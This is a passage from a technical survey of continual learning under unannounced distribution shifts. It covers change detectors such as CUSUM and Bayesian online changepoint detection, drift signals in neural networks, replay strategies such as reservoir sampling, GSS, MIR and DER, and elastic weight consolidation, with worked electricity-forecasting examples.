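These figures assume that readings are independent, but hourly demand readings are not. Bourazas gives an example in which each deviation includes half of the previous one, and the false-alarm interval falls from 200 to 38. The usual remedy is to monitor the errors of a time-series model instead of the raw readings. This works to the extent that the model has removed the correlation.

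After an alarm, the learner must also decide which recent readings belong to the new regime. The standard estimate places the shift just after the score was last zero. In the textbook data, that is reading 2, which is six readings too early. A learner using this estimate would assign six readings from the old regime to the new one, contaminating the new regime's data even though the alarm was correct.

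### Why small shifts take longer to detect

CUSUM's general form adds $\log\,(p_1(x)/p_0(x))$ at each reading, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities before and after the shift. The average of this quantity after the shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old regime to the new one:

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \int p_1(x) \log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\, dx$$

The divergence measures how much evidence for the new regime one reading provides on average. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a jump of δ in the mean, the log ratio is $\delta(y - \delta/2)$ and the divergence is $\delta^2/2$. A jump of 1 gives increments of $y - 0.5$, as in the worked example, and a divergence of 0.5.

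CUSUM in this form solves Lorden's problem exactly, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes. When the required false-alarm interval γ is large, its delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that the detector must accumulate $\ln \gamma$ units of evidence, and each reading after the shift supplies $D$ of them. The logarithm appears because chance rarely produces strong evidence. When nothing has changed, a likelihood ratio of $e^b$ in favour of a shift has a probability of at most $e^{-b}$. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) therefore gives a delay of about $b/D$ for a threshold of $b$, and a false-alarm interval that grows like $e^b$.

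The formula is only accurate for very long false-alarm intervals. With γ = 931 and $D$ = 0.5 it gives 13.7 readings, more than CUSUM's actual 10.4, because it leaves out constant terms. It is more useful for showing how the delay scales. A jump half as large has a quarter of the divergence, so at very long intervals the delay should be four times as long. In the SAS table, a CUSUM tuned to a jump of half a standard deviation ($k = 0.25$, $h = 8$) has a delay of 28.8 readings, nearly three times as long, and somewhat more false alarms, with an interval of 737. Keeping $k = 0.5$ makes the delay 38 readings, because the jump only cancels the allowance and the score has to reach the threshold through random variation. Even a perfectly tuned detector is subject to this limit. To detect the jump sooner, the learner needs a more informative signal, such as a meter at the factory.

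### A probability for every possible starting point

The likelihood-ratio form of CUSUM requires the new regime's density, which the learner seldom knows in advance. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a probability for every possible run length $r$, the number of readings since the last shift. A hazard $H$ gives the prior probability of a shift at each step. When a reading $x_t$ arrives, the algorithm does four things:

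1. For every run length $r$, it computes $\pi^{(r)}$, the probability of $x_t$ given the last $r$ readings.
2. In the growth step, it moves $P(r)\,\pi^{(r)}(1-H)$ to run length $r + 1$.
3. In the reset step, it gathers $\sum_r P(r)\,\pi^{(r)} H$ at run length zero.
4. It divides everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 and have averaged zero for a long time. The prior for a new regime's mean is normal, centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3. Let $H = 0.01$, so the long run continues with probability 0.99 and a new run begins at the next reading with probability 0.01. The example ignores other recent starting points to keep the arithmetic short.

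Demand then comes in three standard deviations below the forecast. The density of that error is 0.0044 under the long run and 0.0804 under a new run. Multiplying these by 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.00439 and 0.00080, which total 0.00519. The growth step keeps 99% of each product, and the reset step sums the remaining 1%. Dividing by the total gives the second column of probabilities below. The third column gives the probabilities after another error of −3, which a run that already contains one such error predicts well.

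| Hypothesis | Before | After one error of −3 | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old regime continues | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| A new run began with the first −3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| A new run began with the second −3 | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A new run begins with the next reading | – | – | 0.01 |

If the second error had been 0, the old regime's probability would have returned to 0.97.

With a constant hazard, the probability of run length zero equals $H$ after every reading, whatever the data. An alarm should therefore depend on the total probability of short runs, which is 0.92 here. The method can also forecast without raising an alarm, by averaging the forecasts of all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the predicted error moves from 0 to −0.41 and then to −2.59.

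The list of run lengths grows with the stream, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail once its total probability falls below, say, 0.0001. The average amount of computation per reading then depends on how long regimes last. They tested the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well. The run length dropped at the abrupt changes in the mean, and the predictions became less certain just after each change, when there were few readings from the new layer of rock.

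The method assumes that the parameters before and after a shift are independent, so when the factory reopens, the forecaster starts again from the prior rather than from the parameters estimated when the factory was last open.

### Signals inside a neural network

A deep network trained on images or text rarely has a usable formula for $p_0$ or $p_1$, so it needs a substitute signal, the simplest of which is its own loss. A sudden peak in the loss suggests a shift, while a plateau suggests that the network has adapted to the current data and could safely consolidate what it has learned. Aljundi and colleagues use the loss this way.

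*Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces D3A, which compares the average of the latest forecast losses with the average since the last reset. When the recent average is significantly higher, D3A retrains the whole forecaster on recent and historical data. Across six datasets, D3A reduced mean squared error by 43.9% for a simple convolutional network and by 33.3% for FSNet, a stronger online forecaster.

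Detection may not account for all of D3A's results, because D3A also retrains at fixed intervals, even without an alarm, and adds noise to old examples to bring them closer to the new data. Its test also divides the difference by the wrong standard error. It uses the standard error of a mean over all losses since the reset, although the recent average covers only a small window. If the losses were independent, then with 2,500 losses and a window of 100, the score would have a standard deviation of about 5 from chance alone, rather than 1.

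A shift is also harder to detect from the loss of a model that is still training, because the model's adaptation removes the evidence. Suppose the data shift by one standard deviation and the forecaster corrects a tenth of the remaining error each hour. The average error is then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. CUSUM's average gain turns negative after seven readings, when the gains total only 1.7, far below the threshold of 5. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the forecaster avoids this problem.

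Another substitute is the likelihood of incoming data under a model of past inputs. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay*, Pfülb and Gepperth (2021) fit a mixture of Gaussians to the images seen so far. The likelihood of incoming data drops when images of an unfamiliar class begin to arrive, and this drop marks a boundary. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* instead monitors prediction uncertainty and reports greater sensitivity than existing methods.

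### LargeMonitor and FiUni

Two methods from 2026 take their signal from large pretrained models that stay frozen, so the learner's own training cannot distort it.

LargeMonitor, by Yuan and colleagues, passes each batch of images through DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. It scores how similar the batch's features are to those of recent images in a buffer, and uses a CUSUM test to detect drops in that score. The test's baseline is a rolling median, and its allowance and threshold scale with the score's usual variation.

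Yuan and colleagues tested LargeMonitor on streams where new classes arrive in separate blocks, where classes overlap, and where the classes stay the same but the images change in style or setting. Results depended on the threshold and the size of the vision model. On CORe50, where the shifts are subtle, the largest model's detection-error score was 159 at a threshold of 2, zero at thresholds from 6 to 12, and 1 at 16. The smallest model's score was never below 7. With the largest model, a threshold of 6 worked well on all four datasets in this comparison, giving scores between 0 and 5. This partly supports the claim that LargeMonitor needs no tuning for each dataset, but only when it uses the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues do not report detection delays or false-alarm rates.

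The researchers tested whether the alarms help a learner by using them to temporarily change how many updates MVP, an existing continual-learning method, makes per batch. The table shows accuracy in percent on streams with overlapping classes.

| Dataset | Stored images | Stream average, MVP alone | With alarms | Final, MVP alone | With alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
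| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,000 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 2,000 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 49.3 |

Knowing the boundaries helped this learner a little. The improvement in the stream average on ImageNet-R is fairly clear, but most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and two are negative.

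LargeMonitor also uses a vision-language model to identify the kind of shift. For example, it trains more when new classes appear, and it trains less and stores fewer images when the images are corrupted. On a stream that mixed these shifts, this raised average accuracy over the stream from 80.5% to 82.1% and final accuracy from 82.1% to 82.2%. The paper's text calls the better version "oracle", so it is unclear whether the diagnoses came from the model or from the true labels.

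FiUni, which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, designed for language models, compares the directions in which different batches would push the weights. For a chosen layer, it collects the inputs $x$ and the gradients $\delta$ at the output, and averages $xx^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ over a few examples. The leading eigenvectors of each average span the directions that matter most for that batch. If $U_i$ and $U_j$ hold $r$ such directions for two batches, their overlap is

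$$s_U = \frac{1}{r} \lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F^2$$

The overlap equals 1 when the two sets span the same space and 0 when they are orthogonal. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. FiUni compares each new batch with every stored regime by averaging the overlaps for inputs and gradients. If the average is high, it reuses the stored adapter (a small trainable addition to the frozen model). If the average is moderate, it enlarges that adapter, and if it is low, it creates a new one. FiUni reuses or creates an adapter only after two consecutive batches give the same result.

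In tests on 15 text tasks, related tasks mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9 and unrelated ones below 0.6. FiUni detected some switches that caused no sharp peak in the loss, such as the one from Amazon reviews to Yahoo questions. It also kept using the adapter from Yelp reviews when Amazon reviews arrived, which is sensible but would count as a missed boundary under strict scoring.

The table compares its final accuracy with SeqLoRA, which trains a single adapter on the whole stream and detects nothing.

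| Model | Stream | SeqLoRA | FiUni |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 4 tasks | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| T5-Large | 15 tasks | 4.2 | 68.3 |
| T5-Large | TRACE (8 varied tasks) | 12.1 | 32.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4 tasks | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 15 tasks | 65.9 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TRACE | 28.2 | 55.2 |

FiUni both detects shifts and separates the updates for different regimes, so we can't tell from the table how much detection contributed. FiUni roughly matched methods that were given the boundaries, which is a better indication. On the 15 tasks, the best of those methods without replay scored 70.0% with T5-Large and 74.2% with LLaMA. Han and colleagues don't report detection delays or false-alarm rates. They set some thresholds separately for each model and chose the waiting periods between new adapters partly by benchmark.

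### Hard cases

In the shuffled-digit experiment of He and colleagues, the labels change while the inputs stay the same. Pfülb and Gepperth's density model and LargeMonitor cannot detect this kind of change because they use only the images. The factory's closure is the same kind of change if the forecaster's inputs are only the hour and the temperature. FiUni's gradients do depend on the labels, but FiUni could still miss the shift. If the pretrained model's predictions carry no information about the correct label, swapping two equally common labels leaves the overall mix of output gradients unchanged. The loss reveals the change as soon as the true labels arrive, but D3A ignores falls in loss, so it would miss a shift to a regime that is easier to forecast.

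A short regime can end before the alarm. If the factory closes for six hours and demand falls by one standard deviation, CUSUM's score rises by about 3 on average, which is usually not enough to trigger the alarm. The learner then assigns six factory-closed readings to A. FiUni's confirmation rule prevents it from creating an adapter for a regime that lasts a single batch. After creating an adapter, FiUni waits 10 to 100 steps, depending on the model and benchmark, before it can create another.

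Outliers cause the opposite error, a false alarm. One faulty reading six standard deviations below the forecast adds 5.5 to the score, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Capping each reading at 2 standard deviations prevents this, but then every alarm takes at least four readings. Without the cap, a genuine jump of three standard deviations takes an average of 2.6. The Bayesian method recovers well from one bad reading, as the example showed, but two in a row look much like a new regime. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the method to data with outliers. D3A's regular resets also help, since they stop a few huge losses from inflating its baseline indefinitely.

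Slow drift has no single moment of change to detect. If demand falls by 0.01 standard deviations an hour, the shift takes 50 hours to equal CUSUM's allowance, and without noise the score would cross the threshold after about 80 hours. A rolling baseline makes the drift even harder to detect. The median of the last 48 readings trails it by only about 0.24 standard deviations, less than the allowance, so the score builds up only by chance. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that LargeMonitor can detect very gradual shifts late or miss them unless the vision model is large.

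### Declaring a change or adapting all the time

A learner could avoid these problems by never declaring a change. The exponentially weighted average, for example, moves its forecast a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new reading:

$$z_n = \lambda x_n + (1-\lambda)\, z_{n-1}$$

With λ = 0.2, this forecast closes about 89% of the gap within ten readings of a jump, roughly when CUSUM would raise its alarm. The same average can also detect jumps. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports a delay of 10.36 readings for a jump of one standard deviation, nearly the same as CUSUM's delay at the same false-alarm interval.

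A forecaster that adapts quickly also follows noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that in neural forecasters, a large learning rate adapts quickly but makes the model too sensitive to noise, while a small one adapts too slowly. A rough calculation shows when detection helps. It assumes a regime of 1,000 independent readings that begins with a jump, and adds up each method's squared error beyond that of a forecaster that knows the mean. The detector is a two-sided CUSUM, and the forecaster starts a fresh average after each alarm. The total for this method includes the error from about two false alarms but ignores any others that occur while the fresh average is still imprecise.

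| Method | Jump of 1 standard deviation | Jump of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, λ = 0.03 | 32 | 168 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.1 | 58 | 100 |
| CUSUM with restart | 31 | 44 |

A well-chosen λ does as well as detection for the small jump, but for the large one detection more than halves the extra error, even compared with the best λ for that jump. Explicit detection is therefore most useful when shifts are large, abrupt and rare, while continuous adaptation suits small or frequent shifts and slow drift. Adams and MacKay's weighted forecast falls between the two, adapting fast when the evidence for a shift is strong and slowly otherwise.

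If regimes return, the forecaster needs to retain what it learned from earlier ones as well as predict accurately in the present. Although an alarm comes late, it gives the forecaster a chance to save what it learned from A before training on B overwrites it. For instance, the forecaster could save a copy of its weights every six hours and keep the last two days' worth. After an alarm, it would store the newest copy from before the estimated start of the shift. An estimate that is a few hours too early would do little harm, because that copy would lack only the last few hours of training on A.

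## Replaying old examples when boundaries are unknown

Saving a copy of the weights in time depends on an alarm. Replay, which trains on old examples together with new ones, does not. The learner keeps a buffer of at most $M$ past examples. At every step it draws a few of them and adds their loss to the loss on the new data:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \big[\, \ell(\theta; A_t) + \ell(\theta; B_t) \,\big]$$

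Here $A_t$ is the batch that has just arrived and $B_t$ is the batch from the buffer. *Beyond Class Marginals* (Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye, 2026) uses this form for task-free streams. If the two batches are the same size, replay roughly doubles the computation per step. Replay often needs less computation than that, because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it, as van de Ven and colleagues point out.

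### Why replay finds the shared solution

In the two-weight example of avoidable forgetting, plain training on B stops at (1, 1), although (0, 2) solves both tasks. If every step on B also replays A, the combined gradient is $(w_1 + e,\; e)$, where $e = w_1 + w_2 - 2$ is the error on B. This gradient is zero only when $e = 0$ and $w_1 = 0$, which is the point (0, 2).

The weights take an indirect route there. With steps of size 0.1 from (0, 0), the first step is the same as in plain training, because A's loss starts at zero. After eight steps, $w_1$ has risen to 0.58 and A's loss to 0.17. The replayed examples then pull $w_1$ back while $w_2$ keeps rising, and after 100 steps the weights are at (0.02, 1.97). Replay therefore allows some forgetting just after a shift and repairs it later, whereas the gradient projection rule blocks the harmful part of each step.

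### Reservoir sampling

The learner has to decide which examples to keep without knowing how long the stream will be or where its regimes begin. Reservoir sampling, which Vitter described in 1985, handles both problems:

1. Store the first $M$ examples.
2. When example $n$ arrives, with $n > M$, draw a whole number $r$ from 1 to $n$, all equally likely.
3. If $r \le M$, put the new example in slot $r$ and discard the old one. Otherwise discard the new example.

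After $n$ examples, each of them is in the buffer with probability $M/n$. The proof is by induction. The claim is true at $n = M$, when everything is stored. Suppose it holds after $n-1$ examples. Example $n$ enters with probability $M/n$, as required. An example already in the buffer loses its slot only if $r$ equals that slot's number, which has probability $1/n$. Its chance of being there after step $n$ is therefore

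$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac1n\right) = \frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}$$

With 500 slots, the electricity forecaster has about 333 readings from A and 167 from B when the factory reopens at hour 3,000. It didn't need to detect any change in the data to collect them.

Giving every example an equal chance of staying in memory works poorly in longer streams if the rare regimes are the ones worth remembering. After 50,000 examples, a 500-slot memory holds 1% of them, so about 10 remain from a regime that supplied 1,000. If each step replays ten examples, one from that regime appears about every five steps. A regime that supplied only 100 examples has one left on average, and a 37% chance of having none.

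### Keeping examples with different gradients

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, tried to protect rare data without using task labels. They treat each past example as a constraint. A step on new data should not raise the loss on that example, so the gradients for the new data and the past example should have a non-negative inner product. Because a small buffer can't hold all the constraints, their method, GSS, keeps examples whose gradients point in very different directions, on the grounds that near-duplicates add little.

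The version of GSS that needs less computation stores a score with each example. When a new example arrives, the learner computes its gradient and those of ten random examples from the buffer. The new example's score $c$ is the highest cosine similarity between its gradient and the other ten, plus 1. Once the buffer is full, the new example can enter only if $c < 1$, meaning that its gradient has a negative cosine similarity with all ten. The learner then picks a stored example $i$ with probability proportional to its score $C_i$, and the new example replaces it with probability $C_i/(C_i + c)$. A new example with a score of 0.6 would replace a picked example with a score of 1.8 three times in four.

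The original GSS results are now mostly of historical interest, but one comparison is still useful. On streams of handwritten digits where one task supplied 2,000 images and the other four supplied 200 each, average accuracy was 69.1% with a 300-slot reservoir and 78.0% with GSS. Larger gains elsewhere in the paper are less informative because the random baseline there was not a reservoir and heavily favoured recent data. On CIFAR-10, 849 of its 1,000 slots held images from the last task.

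On balanced streams the advantage disappears. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) reports that with 500 memory slots on CIFAR-10, GSS reached 49.7% accuracy and plain replay 57.7%. GSS also ran at a fifth of the speed of the paper's own method. A newer engineering study also found little benefit from diversity, though it involved two known stages rather than an unmarked stream. In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), keeping a random 10% of the old car designs recovered nearly half the benefit of keeping them all, and choosing a diverse 10% improved the error reductions by only 1 to 2 percentage points more. Selecting for diversity seems worthwhile mainly when the stream is badly unbalanced.

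### Choosing which stored examples to replay

Even a well-stocked buffer is too large to replay in full at every step. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), from Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, replays the examples that the coming update would harm most. It keeps an ordinary reservoir and changes only the draw:

1. Compute the weights $\theta^v$ that a step on the new batch alone would produce.
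2. Draw 50 random candidates from the buffer.
3. Score each one by how much its loss would rise, $\ell(f_{\theta^v}(x), y) - \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$.
4. Discard $\theta^v$, and make the real update on the new batch plus the ten candidates with the highest scores.

In the two-weight example at (0.2, 0.2), a further step on B would raise A's loss by 0.045 and lower B's by 0.46. MIR would therefore replay examples of A and skip any examples of B in the buffer, which the new data already cover.

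MIR requires an extra gradient computation and evaluates each candidate twice. In 2019, it reached 47.6% accuracy after a single pass through CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images per class, compared with 41.3% for random replay. The extra computation does not explain the gain, because giving random replay five updates per batch instead of one raised its accuracy only to 42.4%. With 20 stored images per class, MIR's advantage shrank to about two percentage points.

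The replay rule of Lin and colleagues does nearly the opposite of MIR. It picks the eight of 16 random candidates whose gradients are most similar to those of the current data, and this cut the miss rate on the newest driving dataset by 26% compared with random replay. The two results are compatible because MIR relies on replay alone to protect old knowledge, while Lin and colleagues already protect it with gradient projection and can use replay to learn the new data faster.

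### Storing what the model used to predict

Dark Experience Replay (DER), the method of Buzzega and colleagues, stores the network's outputs along with each input. The outputs are logits, the raw scores for each class before conversion to probabilities. If $z$ is the stored vector and $h_\theta(x)$ the network's current output, DER minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\, \lVert z - h_\theta(x) \rVert^2$$

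where the average runs over a reservoir. A label records only that an image is a 2. The logits also record that the network found it rather like a 3, so each slot holds more information at almost no cost in memory: ten extra numbers for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072.

DER stores the outputs the model gave when each example arrived, and just after an abrupt shift those outputs can be wrong. In the first hours after the factory closes, the forecaster still predicts factory-open demand. DER would store those forecasts and later train the model to reproduce them. DER++ therefore also stores the true target and adds the ordinary loss on it, with its own weight $\beta$.

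The 2020 accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, show when this helps:

| Stored images | Plain replay | DER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| 500 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| 5,120 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |

The richer targets matter most when the buffer is tiny. But these networks made 50 passes over each task, which a one-pass learner cannot do. Buzzega and colleagues also built a one-pass stream, MNIST-360, in which digits rotate gradually, the classes change abruptly, and each pair of classes appears three times. Training without replay scored 19.1% on this stream. With the smallest buffer they tried, plain replay scored 49.3%, DER 55.2% and DER++ 54.2%. With the largest, all three scored between 75% and 76.1%.

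### Recent results at matched cost

Results from 2026 suggest that having a buffer matters far more than refining how it is used. Dai and colleagues changed only the order of replay, keeping the storage rule, the loss and the number of replayed examples the same. When a buffer holds 200 classes and each step replays eight at random, a class returns every 25 steps on average, but the longest wait in a 3,000-step run was 263 steps. Replaying every class once in shuffled order before reshuffling caps the wait at 49 steps. In one-pass, task-free image streams, this ordering raised final accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 percentage points. With pretrained networks and larger replay batches, the ordering made no material difference.

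Adding replay at all has a much larger effect, at least when new classes keep arriving. In *MANGO* (2026), a 4,000-image reservoir raised one-pass accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 1.7% to 12.3%. The full MANGO method, which also learns how strongly to restrain each weight, reached 20.6%, but it relies on task boundaries because it refreshes its reference weights at the end of each task. On CLEAR-10, where the classes stay fixed and the images change, accuracy was 63.0% without replay, 67.1% with it and 67.7% with the full method. The electricity stream also has fixed classes and changing data, so replay has less forgetting to prevent.

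Detectors can also help fill the buffer. Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, started with a traffic-sign classifier that scored 95.3% on its original data and 71.3% on images like those in the new stream. They then updated it on the stream, where the mix of classes changed from block to block. The figures are percentages averaged over the run.

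| Training | Original data | Stream data |
|---|---|---|
| New images only | 81.2 | 61.9 |
| Replay, stream images stored at random | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Replay, images stored when the model is unsure | 94.5 | 74.9 |
| Replay, images stored when model and driver disagree | 94.2 | 69.5 |

Random replay prevented forgetting but did not help the classifier learn anything useful about the stream. Storing images with uncertain predictions did help, while choosing images with the disagreement detector worked no better than choosing them at random. On photographs of diseased leaves, both the uncertainty and disagreement detectors beat random storage by about two points on the stream.

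Comparing replay with other families of methods takes more care, because each family uses memory differently. *LibContinual* (2025) argues that reported accuracies are often misleading unless stored data, model copies and other additions all count toward one memory budget. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared replay with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. It gave replay up to 6,200 images, which take up roughly as much memory as the penalty adds on a small convolutional network. Replay won at every buffer size on ResNets, a family of deeper networks, but lost at every size on the small network. The tasks had known boundaries, so these results may not carry over to streams with unknown ones.

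Replaying many stored examples can also make continual learning close to retraining on a growing pool. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) notes this about replaying 80 stored examples with five new ones, which makes about 94% of each update old data.

### When old examples slow adaptation

The buffer changes slowly by design. A hundred hours after the factory closes, only about 24 of the forecaster's 500 slots hold readings from B. If the forecaster cannot distinguish the regimes, every replayed reading from A pulls its forecasts back towards the old demand.

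Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple model of the trade-off. A learner estimates the current level from $n_f$ fresh readings and $n_o$ old ones that are off by $M$ (here the size of the shift, not of the buffer), all with noise variance $\sigma^2$. If it gives the old average a weight of $\beta$, the mean squared error and the best weight are

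$$\mathcal{E}(\beta) = \beta^2\left(M^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_o}\right) + (1-\beta)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_f}, \qquad \beta^\star = \frac{1}{1 + n_f/n_o + n_f M^2/\sigma^2}$$

With 500 old readings, ten fresh ones and a shift of one standard deviation, the best weight on the old data is 0.09. Weighting old and new data equally, as a replay step with equal batches does, gives an error of 0.28, nearly three times the 0.10 from the fresh readings alone. If the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, the best weight on the old data is 0.89, which gives an error of 0.01.

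Yang and colleagues then trained a simulated walking robot and changed the strength of its joints partway through training. One learner replayed all past transitions, another replayed only the latest 10,000 (about 20 episodes), and a third replayed a selection chosen for diversity. The table gives each learner's average return after the change (higher is better).

| Change in strength | Everything | Recent only | Diverse |
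|---|---|---|---|
| Halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Deleting old data helped after the permanent change but hurt badly when the old conditions kept recurring. At the first shift, it is impossible to tell whether the old conditions will recur, so the diverse buffer looks like the safest of the three choices, though it reduced performance when nothing changed. Giving less weight to examples that the current model predicted badly did slightly worse than replaying everything, with returns of 163 after the permanent change and 464 under recurrence.

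Too much replay can hinder learning even when the stored data are still valid. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026), a learner trained on three simulated robots in turn did best with a moderate amount of replay. More replay protected the earlier skills further but made the later ones harder to learn.

### When old and new labels conflict

No replay schedule helps if the same input needs different answers in different regimes. In the one-weight example, where the best weight is 0 for A and 2 for B, replaying A with weight $\lambda$ leads to $w = 2/(1+\lambda)$, the same result as penalizing movement away from the old weight. Equal replay ($\lambda = 1$) therefore leaves the learner wrong by 1 in both regimes, regardless of buffer size.

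More sophisticated replay methods do no better when old and new labels conflict. GSS assumes that some update direction satisfies all its constraints, and its paper excludes the case where one input has two different labels. MIR would probably make matters worse, because it replays the stored examples that an update harms most, and those are the ones that contradict the new data.

The remedy is to store whatever identifies the regime, such as the preceding 24 readings, with each example. This context has to be saved when the reading arrives, because the preceding day can't be reconstructed later from a reservoir of isolated hours.

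### Generating examples instead of storing them

Sometimes the learner isn't allowed to keep the data. *Layers Matter* mentions privacy and data-retention rules as a drawback that accuracy tables don't show, and Davalas and colleagues note that storing samples can require users' permission. Generative replay avoids storing raw data by training a second model to produce examples that resemble the old ones. An earlier copy of the main network usually labels these examples.

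The generator learns from the same changing stream, so it can forget too, and it has to replay its own samples. In the 2019 experiments of Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues, generative replay scored 79.3% on digits that arrived two classes at a time, compared with 82.1% for stored images. On digits with shuffled pixels, it scored slightly higher than stored images, 79.7% against 78.9%. The generated digits were often blurred or faded, and the approach was not yet viable on CIFAR-10. Five years later, van de Ven and colleagues still said it was difficult to train a good generator incrementally on complex data.

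Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues stored compressed images, which let them fit nearly ten times as many in the same memory, and reconstructed them for replay. Because all the real images came from the current task and all the reconstructions from earlier ones, the classifier learned to tell them apart and assigned every real test image to the newest classes. Passing the new images through the same compression fixed this problem, although accuracy remained below that of replaying the same number of real images. Replaying a network's internal features instead of its inputs is another way to avoid the problem, but according to van de Ven and colleagues it works well only if the layers that produce those features have had some pretraining.

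## Protecting important weights without a switch signal

A learner that can neither store nor generate old examples can still record which weights its old predictions depended on and make those weights harder to change. The record takes only one or two numbers per weight, however long the stream runs. When shifts are unmarked, the difficulty is knowing when to make the record.

### Elastic weight consolidation

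Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They treat the loss as a negative log-probability. If $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$ are the training data from tasks A and B, Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = L_B(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) + \text{constant}$$

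All the information from A is in the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$, which is far too complicated to store for a neural network. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out how EWC approximates it:

1. Training on A ends at weights $\theta^*$, where $-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$ has a minimum. Near a minimum the function is roughly a quadratic bowl, $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives.
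2. If the network predicts A well, $H$ is roughly the number of examples times the Fisher information matrix.
3. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, one value $F_i$ per weight, and replaces the number of examples with an adjustable strength $\lambda$.

The learner then trains on B with the loss

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

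The penalty acts like a spring on each weight. Its stiffness depends on $F_i$, which measures how much a small change in the weight would alter the network's predictions on A. The inner average is taken over labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

In the two-weight example of avoidable forgetting, task A's input is (1, 0). If the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $w_i$ is $(y-\hat y)\,x_i$. The average of $(y-\hat y)^2$ is 1, so $F = (1, 0)$. EWC therefore penalizes changes to $w_1$ only, and training on B brings the weights to (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

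Many implementations use the true label instead of averaging over the model's predictions, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. This removes all protection in the example. The model fits A exactly, so $y - \hat y$ is zero, both importance values are zero, and training on B ends at (1, 1) again. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) points out that the empirical Fisher generally gives very little weight to examples the model fits well, although later training can still make the model forget them.

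Using the empirical Fisher as a shortcut does less harm on real networks. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 as five two-class tasks, with the task known at all times. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with EWC using the empirical Fisher, and 84.9% with EWC using the exact Fisher.

Keeping only the diagonal also has a drawback. Suppose the learner trains on B first and ends at (1, 1). Moving along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ would not increase the loss on B, but the diagonal penalty penalizes any change in either weight. With $\lambda = 1$, training on A then ends at (0.5, 1), with a loss of 0.125 on each task. The full matrix would again lead to (0, 2).

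### Where EWC needs a boundary

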